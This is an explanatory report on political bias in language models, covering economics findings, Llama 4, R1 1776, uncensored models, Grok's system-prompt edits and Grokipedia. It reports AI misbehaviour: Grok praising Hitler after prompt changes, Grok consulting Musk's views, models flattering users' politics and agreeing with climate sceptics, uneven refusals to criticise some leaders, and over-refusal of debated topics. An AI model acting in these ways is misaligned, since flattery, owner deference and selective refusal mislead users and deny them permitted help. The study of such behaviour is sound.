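Economics offers a more direct test, because a model's answers can be checked against published studies. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, collected findings from leading journals on whether one thing raises or lowers another. They identified 878 findings where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, and where the published result matched one of those expectations. Of these, 507 (57.7%) matched the interventionist expectation and 371 matched the market one.

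A perfectly accurate model would therefore side with the interventionists more often. Because the evidence is uneven, making the model neutral by having it side with each view equally often would require 68 wrong answers and reduce its accuracy to 92.3%.

Real models also made errors that leaned the same way. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged 70.3% when the evidence favoured intervention and 59.8% when it favoured markets. The gap was almost as large when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty. Correcting this part of the lean by making the models as accurate on the market side as on the intervention side would raise their overall accuracy by more than four points.

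Ideology may not explain the whole gap, because a model that defaults to the more common direction in uncertain cases will be more accurate on findings in that direction. The models' predictions favoured intervention 59.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the findings did. Two Claude models were slightly more accurate on the market side, so the gap is not inevitable.

The 57.7% figure depends on which questions economists study and which results journals publish, so it also does not measure how far reality leans left. It relies on four language models' classifications of what each side would expect, although two economists accepted at least 93% of the classifications they checked.

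Researchers' politics could influence the evidence too. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 71 research teams that used the same data to test whether immigration affects support for social programmes. An earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that teams of pro-immigration researchers found more positive effects than anti-immigration teams. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced the result to a coding error that excluded 80 estimates from four teams. After they corrected the error, the ideological effect was no longer statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that politics distorts research, though it can't show that the published record is free of bias.

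### Accuracy and the political midpoint

On some questions, a developer must choose between training a model to be accurate and training it to take the midpoint between two political sides. For example, strong expert evidence shows that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. If one party accepts this and many in the other reject it, an answer halfway between them would present a well-supported finding as an open question.

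Whether the state should execute murderers is partly a moral question. Evidence can help show whether executions deter crime or how often courts convict innocent people, but not whether some crimes deserve death. A model can report the evidence accurately and present both moral positions well. Moving the fact-trained reward models towards the middle on the moral question would not make them less accurate. It may also reduce approval only slightly, since the drop averaged less than 10% in the experiment by Stray and colleagues.

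Many questions involve disputes about both facts and values. A user who asks about a carbon tax needs an accurate account of what causes warming, the best estimates of what the tax would do, and a fair account of how people weigh its costs. Political Consistency Training rewards the midpoint for the whole answer by scoring it between a left and a right example. If a developer does this, the result depends on how those examples treat the facts. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes the US government's demand for models that are both truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, which faces the same conflict.

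Measuring accuracy and political preference separately would help. *Polistemics* (2026) does something similar by scoring a model's impartiality separately from whether it expresses the right degree of certainty. Rozado and Tetlock propose combining two measures:

ideological bias = viewpoint preference × (1 − epistemic integrity),

where epistemic integrity runs from 0 to 1 and covers accuracy, consistent standards and fair use of evidence. A model with perfect integrity has no bias under this formula, however strongly it prefers one side. That makes sense for global warming, but a model could handle every fact about the death penalty perfectly, always argue for abolition and still score zero. On questions of value, a developer would also need paired prompts.

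The choice of sources can also reduce accuracy. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot, each built to use only certain websites. Both labelled most headlines correctly, but the right-leaning one was slightly less accurate in both studies, and the researchers attribute accuracy partly to the permitted sources. A developer who corrects a left lean by adding right-leaning sources should therefore check factual accuracy before and after. Rozado and Tetlock's results suggest that accuracy and political neutrality can also support each other, because prompts that emphasised rigorous reasoning partly reduced the models' political bias.

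## Llama 4 and R1 1776: fewer refusals compared with more balance

In early 2025, Meta released Llama 4, which it said handled contentious issues more fairly than earlier models, and Perplexity, an AI search company, released R1 1776, which it said was free of Chinese censorship. Both models decline fewer political questions than the models they replaced, but the evidence that their answers are more balanced is weaker.

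### Meta's three measures

Meta wrote in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics, and blamed the kinds of training data available on the internet. It wanted Llama to explain both sides of an issue without favouring either, and reported three signs of progress over Llama 3.3.

| Measure | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
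| Refusals on debated topics | 7% | Below 2% |
| Refusals that treat the two sides unequally | Not given | Below 1% |
| Answers with a strong political lean | Twice Llama 4's rate | Comparable to Grok's rate |

The refusal rate measures how restricted a model is, not how balanced.

The rate of unequal refusals measures balance only in refusals, and it tends to fall when refusals become rare. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 pairs of prompts. If the model refuses 7% of the 200 prompts, up to 14 pairs could be unequal. If it refuses 2%, at most four could be. A model that refused only one side would therefore seem to improve just by refusing less often. Meta's figure is below this 4% maximum, which suggests that Llama 4's few refusals mostly covered both sides, if Meta used similar questions for both measures.

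The rate of strongly leaning answers comes closest to measuring the content of Llama's answers. But it leaves out milder slants, and Meta did not separate left-leaning answers from right-leaning ones. A model with a few strongly leaning answers, all to the left, would score better than a model with more of them split evenly between left and right. Meta also reported the rate only in comparison with other models.

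### What Meta disclosed and what critics said

Meta described Llama 4's post-training in general terms, as a light round of fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO. It did not explain which step reduced the lean, and Gizmodo pointed out that it had not disclosed the training data either. Meta had blamed the data for the lean, but outsiders can't tell whether it changed the data or only the post-training. If it rebalanced the pre-training text, Llama 4 is a rare large-scale test of whether that works. If it changed only the post-training, the result suggests that a developer can halve the rate of strongly leaning answers without changing the pre-training text.

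Experts told Axios that Meta seemed to be catering to the right's campaign against "woke" AI more than pursuing neutrality. 404 Media complained that Meta had singled out political lean when researchers had mostly documented discrimination by race, gender and nationality. Both complaints may be fair, but neither is evidence of whether Llama 4 became more balanced.

The Advocate reported on tests of Llama 4 by GLAAD, an American LGBTQ rights organisation. Llama 4 listed conversion therapy (attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity) among approaches that "some individuals explore". It recommended several providers, with a caveat that the practice is controversial. A GLAAD spokesperson quoted by AI Magazine (2025) called this "both-sidesism" and noted that all the major medical and psychological organisations condemn the practice. A few examples can't show how often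 Llama 4 does this, or whether Llama 3.3 did it less, but they show that accuracy and the political midpoint can conflict over a medical finding.

### Llama 4 in outside tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses paired prompts to test models for even-handedness. Llama 4 scored 66%, well below GPT-5 at 89%, two Claude models at 95%, Grok 4 at 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

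The exact figure deserves some caution because Anthropic competes with Meta and used its own model as the grader. When Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. Meta might not count such an answer as a refusal either, so a refusal rate below 2% may overstate how willing Llama 4 is to help.

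Llama 4 looks more balanced on questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three sets of political questions. On the Political Compass Test, which they scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right), Llama 4 Maverick scored −0.42 and the other five scored between −1.10 and −1.23. Llama 4 was still left of centre on all three sets. The study did not include Llama 3.3, so it can't show that Meta's changes caused the weaker lean.

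GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored further left than Llama 4 on the questionnaire but were more even-handed with paired prompts. A developer can therefore move a model's stated opinions closer to the centre and still have a model that helps one side more than the other.

Even the questionnaire score depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel added a sentence in which the user identified as a conservative Republican, then asked 500 survey questions on which the parties differ most. The sentence reduced the share of questions on which each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats from between 70% and 77% to between 14% and 43%. All six models, including Llama 4, were then closer to Republicans on most questions. Telling the models that the user was a progressive Democrat had about an eighth of the effect. When the researchers asked what answer an unidentified user wanted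 to hear, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time. Part of the measured lean may therefore come from models adapting their answers to a presumed left-wing questioner. Agreeing with whoever is asking is probably not what Meta meant by its goal of not favouring some views over others.

Llama 4 also refuses some political requests very unevenly. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested models from Meta and four other companies. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) concludes that the models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. Fortune (2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick wrote every critical flyer that the testers requested about Donald Trump and several other leaders, but refused all five requests about each of Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the king of Cambodia.

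Five requests per leader is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be chance. Meta's figure of under 1% unequal refusals may be accurate for the questions it chose and still not capture these cases. Meta has since released another model, Muse Spark, which it says it tested against policies "to ensure ideological balance".

### R1 1776 and the answers behind the censorship

Perplexity released R1 1776 in February 2025 and named it after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. It is a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. The original R1 blocks many questions about subjects the Chinese government censors.

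"Blocks" covers two behaviours. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 blocked but other companies' models did not. R1 openly refused only about 3% of them and gave the other 97% a stock answer favourable to China, such as the claim that Taiwan has always been part of the country. Perplexity therefore had to replace slanted answers as well as remove refusals.

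eWeek describes one of the changes. Asked how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of Nvidia, the American chip company, R1 made no forecast and repeated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 analysed the financial risks, including Chinese export bans or cyberattacks in retaliation.

To build the training set, human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. As *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* explains, Perplexity then used a classifier to find 40,000 user prompts in several languages on those topics, paired each with a factual answer and a chain of reasoning, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of its biggest challenges, but did not disclose where it got them.

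Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 prompts. According to the model's documentation, *R1 1776*, people and AI judges rated how likely a model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. They rated all of R1 1776's answers as uncensored, whereas the original R1 had censored its answers to about 85% of the sensitive questions. Scores on language and mathematics tests barely changed. But the judges were looking for evasion, so an answer that gave only Taiwan's case could have passed as easily as one that also explained China's.

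### Better in English than in Chinese

An independent test of Perplexity's free version of R1 1776 by China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, found that the improvement depended heavily on language. In English, the model handled most contentious questions about China with more nuance than the original. Its Chinese answers were largely unchanged. It still described Taiwan as "an inalienable part of China since ancient times" and praised the Chinese government's record in Xinjiang, where there is extensive evidence of human rights abuses.

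A developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests on politically sensitive subjects, including one for an essay on internet censorship in China. R1 1776 still refused many of them in Chinese, according to a TechCrunch report that Business Ghana republished as *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model, was also less willing to answer in Chinese than in English. The developer suggested a "generalization failure", meaning that what a model learns in one language does not fully carry over to another.

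The original R1's answers already differed by language. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found an anti-American slant in 5.0% of its answers in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, compared with 2.4% in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, and 0.4% in English. Waight and colleagues documented state-scripted news in the Chinese training text, which may help explain the pattern. If so, Perplexity's fine-tuning had to overcome a stronger bias in Chinese than in English.

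It is less clear whether R1 1776 acquired the opposite slant. One user, Charleyxiao, in *Sad to see global research being torn apart because of political stance*, accused Perplexity of imposing a "Western-centric narrative", but offered no measurements. Naseh and colleagues had AI judges compare English answers from R1 1776 and the original model, using questions the original had engaged with. The judges more often rated the original's answers as more accurate and closer to those of an OpenAI model. This suggests that R1 1776 lost some accuracy, but it doesn't show which side the errors favoured.

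### Why a refusal is the easier target

A grader can usually recognise a refusal from a single answer, and the remedy on every topic is to answer the question. To make answers balanced, the developer has to decide what each one should contain, which differs between questions of fact and questions of value. Perplexity, for example, could pick out 40,000 sensitive prompts with a classifier but struggled to find good answers to them.

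Removing refusals can increase the amount of slanted text that people read. Suppose a model refuses 85 out of 100 sensitive questions and slants nine of its 15 answers. If training removes the refusals and changes nothing else, the model will still slant 60% of its answers, but that will now be 60 answers instead of nine.

A less restricted model can also sound balanced while still taking one side. China Media Project tested Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which an American company had trained using R1. Its answer to a question about Taiwan recommended "an open mind and respect for differing perspectives" and then asserted that Taiwan belongs to China. That answer would pass a test for refusals and might pass a careless test for balance.

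### The same models with and without refusals

Perplexity changed R1's refusals and its answers together, so R1 1776 can't show how removing only the refusals affects a political lean. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It compares two models, Nvidia's Bolt and a Chinese model from the Qwen family, with "uncensored" versions that other developers had made by editing out refusals, without training the models on new political answers. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, has a stake in the subject but reports the study's questions and scoring in detail.

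Each model judged pairs of opposing statements, one matching Taiwan's position or the historical record of 1989 and the other matching Beijing's position. The score for a pair is

score = P(yes to the first statement) − P(yes to the second),

where P is the probability that the model answers yes. A score of +1 means that the model always accepts the first statement and rejects the second, and −1 means the reverse. The table shows average scores before and after the removal of refusals.

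| Model and subject | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, Taiwan's status | +0.58 → +0.61 | +0.05 → +0.11 | +0.57 → +0.62 |
| Bolt, events of 1989 | +0.34 → +0.43 | +0.20 → +0.30 | +0.43 → +0.49 |
| Qwen, Taiwan's status | −0.07 → +0.20 | −0.36 → −0.15 | −0.15 → +0.20 |
| Qwen, events of 1989 | +0.09 → +0.52 | −0.01 → +0.42 | +0.06 → +0.67 |

Bolt's scores barely changed. It had refused only one of 243 open questions to begin with, so there were few refusals to remove. But it became more likely to agree with opposing claims. In Traditional Chinese, the probability that it would call Taiwan a country rose from 22% to 51%, and the probability that it would call Taiwan part of the People's Republic rose from 42% to 60%. A tester who asked only one of these questions would have mistaken this for a political shift.

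Qwen's lean did change. The original refused 23 of 27 open questions about 1989, and the uncensored version refused none. Its scores rose most on the statements about 1989, which was partly a gain in accuracy because several of them concern documented events. Its scores on Taiwan's status rose too, although the original had refused only three of the 216 open questions on other subjects. In this model, the edit that removed refusals evidently also affected answers the original was already willing to give.

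But most of the slant on Taiwan's status remained. The uncensored Qwen still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 77% in Traditional Chinese, 98% in Simplified Chinese and 80% in English. It also kept using some of Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 without attributing them to Beijing. Both models were heavily compressed, and yes-or-no questions can't show how a model would explain the dispute, so the size of these shifts may differ in other models or in longer answers.

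A score of +1 on Taiwan's status means complete agreement with one side, so it would not be balance either. Ko gave the uncensored Qwen a four-sentence system prompt that told it, among other things, that Taiwan is a sovereign state. The model's scores on Taiwan's status rose to between +0.93 and +0.97, and the gap between the two Chinese scripts almost disappeared. Ko expects a prompt asserting Beijing's position to work just as well, but did not test one.

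## Grok: an attempt to correct a left lean

Ko changed a model's answers about Taiwan with only a four-sentence system prompt. Elon Musk has been trying since 2023 to change the politics of Grok, the chatbot that his company xAI runs on his social network X, and many of his attempts have also been edits to a system prompt. This is the best-documented attempt by an owner to change the politics of a model already in public use, because Musk complains about Grok's answers in public and xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025.

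### Left of centre from the start

xAI released Grok in late 2023 as an alternative to chatbots that Musk considered "woke". That December, Rozado gave it the Political Compass Test, and it scored as left-leaning and libertarian, much like ChatGPT. Musk promised immediate action to make it more neutral, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023). Rozado concluded that Grok's answers to political questions "tend to often be left of center", a remark that Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quotes along with a warning about the limits of such tests.

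Musk blamed the training data, writing at the time that the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense", according to the newsletter Musk Watch. A year later, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin wrote that the company had struggled to filter ChatGPT's biased answers out of its training data and had confirmed that they were the main reason for Grok's remaining bias.

If Grok leans left because the web as a whole does, xAI needs different training text, but if ChatGPT's answers are the cause, it needs a better filter to remove them. Those answers also reflect OpenAI's post-training, so Grok could have picked up a lean from OpenAI's raters. Neither man published evidence, although Musk admitted in 2026 that xAI had trained Grok partly on the output of OpenAI's models.

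xAI also gave political instructions to its "AI tutors", the people who annotate Grok's training data. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, describes documents that Business Insider obtained. They told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". They also said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and that it should not claim both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

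The last two instructions are compatible with balance. The first, like PoliTune's preference pairs, pushes in one direction with no stopping point, because a tutor who looks only for left-wing slant will never mark an answer down for leaning right. Nobody outside xAI has measured the instructions' effect. By May 2025 Musk was sharing research that put Grok closer to the centre than its rivals, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but he was still unhappy with its answers.

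### The plan to rewrite the training text

In June 2025, a user on X asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Musk called this "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media".

A few days later he announced a much larger remedy, in which Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" and xAI would retrain on the result, as Axios reported. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Snoswell notes that outsiders don't know whether xAI used any of them.

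Musk gave his fullest account of the problem in a July post. He wrote that the web has a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and "a much smaller mountain" of right-wing nonsense, with little in the middle, because "The right doesn't write very much!" Social Media Today quotes the post and offers a rival explanation, that research and reporting more often support left-leaning conclusions on subjects such as vaccines.

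Musk is probably right that the training data contains more left-leaning text, since Ceron and colleagues counted roughly two left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in open training data. Rewriting the data could improve balance with little loss of accuracy on topics where the left has merely written more. But if one side's claims have better evidence, evening out the text would make the model less accurate. Political violence seems to be such a topic, because several studies support the claim that right-wing attacks have been deadlier.

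The plan is also circular. Musk proposed it because he thought Grok made the wrong political judgments, yet it relied on Grok to identify the errors in human knowledge. He would have had to correct Grok before it could produce the data meant to correct it.

### Edits to the system prompt

Rewriting a corpus takes months, while a new system prompt takes effect at once. The table combines accounts by Czopek, The Decoder (*New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*) and heise online (*Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*).

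| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation | Users found the line, and xAI blamed an employee and removed it |
| May | A line about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok raised the subject in replies about baseball and taxes; xAI called the edit unauthorised |
| 4 to 6 July | Assume that media viewpoints are biased; do not avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Answers moved right; on 8 July Grok praised Hitler |
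| After 8 July | The "politically incorrect" line removed | Answers moved sharply left |
| 11 July | Be more independent; do not "blindly trust" the mainstream media | Answers moved right again |

On 15 July, xAI put the "politically incorrect" line back.

The posts of 8 July began with a troll account that used the surname Steinberg and called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok replied that people with such surnames kept appearing in "extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with this, it named Adolf Hitler, and it then called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and took the chatbot offline for a time.

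Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI gave a more detailed explanation on 12 July, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his website. The company had run experiments with the prompt and found three lines responsible. In one, xAI told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said the three lines together led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever views were already in the thread, including hate speech.

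Only one of those three lines is about politics. If xAI's account is right, the incident was partly a failure of tone, because the instruction to match the conversation did the most damage when the conversation was hateful. Snoswell thinks the lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims were probably key factors too. Either way, the political instruction was badly specified. Conservative arguments about taxes and praise of Hitler can both count as politically incorrect, and the published prompt's requirement that such claims be "well substantiated" did not separate the two.

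Grok 4 came out on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The news agency AFP reported, in an article carried by Space Daily, that Grok read Musk's posts before giving a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Asked about the election for mayor of New York, it looked up polls and then Musk's views, and said one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage might conflict with "Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, Grok did not refer to Musk.

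A second note by Willison (2025) reports xAI's explanation. When asked what it thought, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

According to this explanation, no one had told Grok to agree with Musk. The model could identify him as its owner and search the web, which was enough to make some of its answers draw on his political views, a source xAI had not chosen. A developer who tests a model without web access would miss this kind of bias.

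### Forty-one survey questions

The best measurement of the edits' effects comes from the New York Times. Its reporters used Grok's developer interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated the chatbot's earlier behaviour by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

The prompts reversed some answers. On political violence, the 16 May version declined to choose a side "without neutral statistics", while the 6 July version associated the left with more incidents. On 8 July Grok described the number of genders as "potentially infinite", but three days later it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk objected on X and promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility,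 one of his favourite subjects (WBUR, 2025).

The answers as a whole shifted less consistently in the intended direction. By 11 July, more than half had moved to the right, mostly those about government or the economy. About a third had moved to the left, as FlowingData notes, and most of these concerned social issues such as abortion and discrimination. According to heise online, the gap between Grok's positions on different subjects had grown.

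Grok's topics moved in opposite directions, unlike those in the earlier example of three topics and one dial, which all moved the same way. If an instruction pushes answers about the economy right and answers about abortion left, strengthening it will take at least one of them further from the centre.

An average would have hidden most of this. If 21 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 left, all by the same distance, the average would move right by only about a sixth of that distance, (21 − 14)/41, even though 35 answers had changed.

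It isn't clear why the social answers moved left. The instructions to think independently and to distrust the media did not mention abortion or discrimination, so Grok's answers on those topics depended on how it generalised from them. Independent-minded commentators in its training text may often be libertarians, who favour both free markets and legal abortion, though this would not explain the answers on discrimination. Some of the smaller shifts may also be due to chance.

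The pattern continued after July 2025. The 2026 Berkeley study, which used different questions and human readers, found that Grok's answers divided along roughly the same lines.

The Times also tested a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Leaving out the system prompt therefore seems to have undone most of Grok's move to the right. The answers may still lean left, because most studies find that ChatGPT and Gemini do, as eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) points out. Survey questions also don't measure whether Grok helped both sides equally.

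The reporters could replay old prompts because xAI publishes them. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect undisclosed changes. They asked a model a few open questions before and after its system prompt changed, converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the averages of the two batches. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffled answers between the batches many times and counted how often the averages came out as far apart as the real ones. In a test based on Grok 4's own system prompt, the method was right in all 50 comparisons, including 13 in which the prompt had stayed the same. The method doesn't show whether the answers moved left or right, so someone still has to read them.

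### Could xAI not do it, or did it not try?

When Grok 3 came out in February 2025, it criticised Musk and Trump so readily that observers argued about what had gone wrong. Some took it as proof that a lean from training data can be very hard to remove, since Musk had founded xAI largely to build a chatbot that was not "woke" and had paid for an enormous training run, yet the result was not even balanced. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a similar point about the later edits, telling the Times, "It's not that easy to control".

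Others found this implausible, since anyone can get an ordinary chat model to talk like a Republican by asking it to. They suspected Musk had misjudged why other models lean left. If he believed that other companies had deliberately trained their models to be progressive, he might have told his engineers to skip that step and let Grok's views develop naturally. Grok would then have acquired the usual lean from web text, other chatbots' answers and standard post-training.

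The evidence from partisan models supports the sceptics. Rozado and other researchers moved models to the right cheaply, and a company with xAI's resources could have done the same in a week. But the suspicion about Musk's reasoning does not fit the record very well. He was already blaming the internet in December 2023, and xAI later filtered its data and gave its tutors political instructions, so it did try something. There is no public sign that xAI fine-tuned the model on many political answers written from the other side and then tested the result, as the researchers did.

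Musk has said he wants Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking" and politically neutral, and he has demanded that it stop giving particular answers he dislikes. Both camps also treat this as a single goal, but the two aims can conflict. Training can probably change which values a model emphasises without much damage. It is harder to build a model that searches the live web, accurately reports what it finds and still reaches Musk's conclusion about political violence. If xAI failed at that, its failure is weak evidence about how hard a lean is to remove.

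Grok is therefore weak evidence that a bias is harder to train out of a model than to train in. It is better evidence that neutrality is a harder target to hit than a political lean, because xAI moved many answers to the right within days but still had not made Grok's leaning consistent across topics.

### Grok in 2026: different answers for different users

By 2026, Grok's lean depended on the user's politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran scripted conversations in which users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. He compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. Another model scored the answers on abortion from 0 (most opposed to legal access) to 10 (most in favour).

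When Grok 3 took a position, its answers roughly matched the user's politics, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 stopped doing this for liberals, who received answers between 3.9 and 4.7, but continued to do it for conservatives, with answers averaging 3.6 for moderate conservatives and 0.8 for strong ones.

Both versions often refused to take a side. If each refusal counts as a 5, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72, so the averages alone would make both models look nearly neutral. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of other training. The comparison covers only one topic, and Grok 3 gave few conservatives an answer.

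Grok 4.3 also adapted to its users on a question of fact. On a scale where 10 matches the scientific consensus on climate change, it scored 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.8 with strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it agreed with them outright and called the warming mostly natural. The other five systems all scored above 9.4 with the same users. When users who had expressed views on abortion asked about gun control for the first time, only Grok's answers shifted in line with those views.

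In a test before the 2026 midterm elections, Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 races, as Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Other measures, including Anthropic's paired prompts and the average approval ratings in the Berkeley study, point to balance. These tests used different versions of Grok and measured different things. Together they suggest that Grok no longer simply leans left, but they don't support a single conclusion about where it leans now.

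### Grokipedia and the reference text

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, is the closest public counterpart to Musk's plan for a corrected body of knowledge. It opened with about 885,000 articles, which Grok wrote or adapted from Wikipedia. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its text can influence other chatbots whether or not xAI trains Grok on it. Elbouanani and colleagues found that training a model on Grokipedia can shift the model's lean.

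*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises earlier work in which both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in left-leaning ways, with Grokipedia somewhat further right. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that Grokipedia's articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament cited weaker sources than Wikipedia's. Its entries on Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, and Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, also gave more prominence to controversies, including an accusation against Starmer that Musk himself had made. Both politicians are on the left, so these entries can't show whether Grokipedia treats conservatives differently.

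In November 2026, a much larger study, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supported conservatives and the probability that its author supported liberals. A biography's lean was its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability.

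An earlier snapshot, from February, covered 1,162 of these politicians. Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of the Republicans but only 53% of the Democrats. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans and 0.001 for Democrats. The Democratic average was near zero because their biographies had become more conservative in some sentences and more liberal in others by about the same amount. The November figures for the same people were nearly identical.

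This looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but Koch and Posztos found that a politician's ideology explained it better than party did. They had scores for 1,022 of the politicians, based on votes in Congress, from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. As the scores rose, the lean of the biographies rose about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The difference between the two encyclopedias followed a simple line:

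shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology.

The table applies this formula to five positions on the scale.

| Politician's voting score | Shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia |
|---|---|
| −0.6 (very liberal) | 0.07 to the left |
| −0.3 | None |
| 0 | 0.07 to the right |
| +0.3 | 0.14 to the right |
| +0.6 (very conservative) | 0.20 to the right |

The biographies of the most liberal politicians moved left and those of conservatives moved right, so Grokipedia widened the spectrum instead of shifting all of it to one side. But the formula also adds a rightward shift of 0.067 to every biography, and a very conservative politician's biography moved about three times as far as that of an equally liberal one. The importance of this difference depends on whether zero on the voting scale is really the political centre, which is partly a matter of convention.

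Koch and Posztos also checked for personal favouritism. Musk's political fund, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money, a difference well within the margin of error. The test would have detected strong favouritism, though it could have missed a slight effect.

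The classifier can't distinguish a text that takes a side from one that describes a politician's positions. Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia begins the same sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which raised the classifier's estimate of the probability that the author was conservative from almost 0 to almost 1. "Pro-life" is the term that opponents of abortion prefer, but the phrase is also a fair description of DeWine. Part of the stretch may therefore mean only that Grokipedia mentions politicians' views more often. The result was similar for the articles closest in length to Wikipedia's, so the greater length of Grokipedia's articles doesn't explain it.

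Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician the way that politician's supporters would. If so, Grokipedia treats the two sides fairly similarly, apart from the constant, but each of its biographies is more partisan than the Wikipedia biography it was meant to improve on. Musk had complained that the web contained too little centrist political writing, and Grokipedia has less of it on American politicians than Wikipedia does.

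## Neutrality standards at OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government

Musk judged Grok mainly by individual answers he disliked. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead written down how they want their models to handle politics and published tests of whether the models comply, and the US government defines neutrality in its rules for buying AI. All three standards require something like objectivity, but a model could meet one and fail another.

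### OpenAI: objective by default

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, includes a rule headed "Assume an objective point of view". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it among the rules that a user can override. A user can therefore get a partisan speech about tariffs by asking for one, and the objectivity rule applies when nobody has asked the model to take a side.

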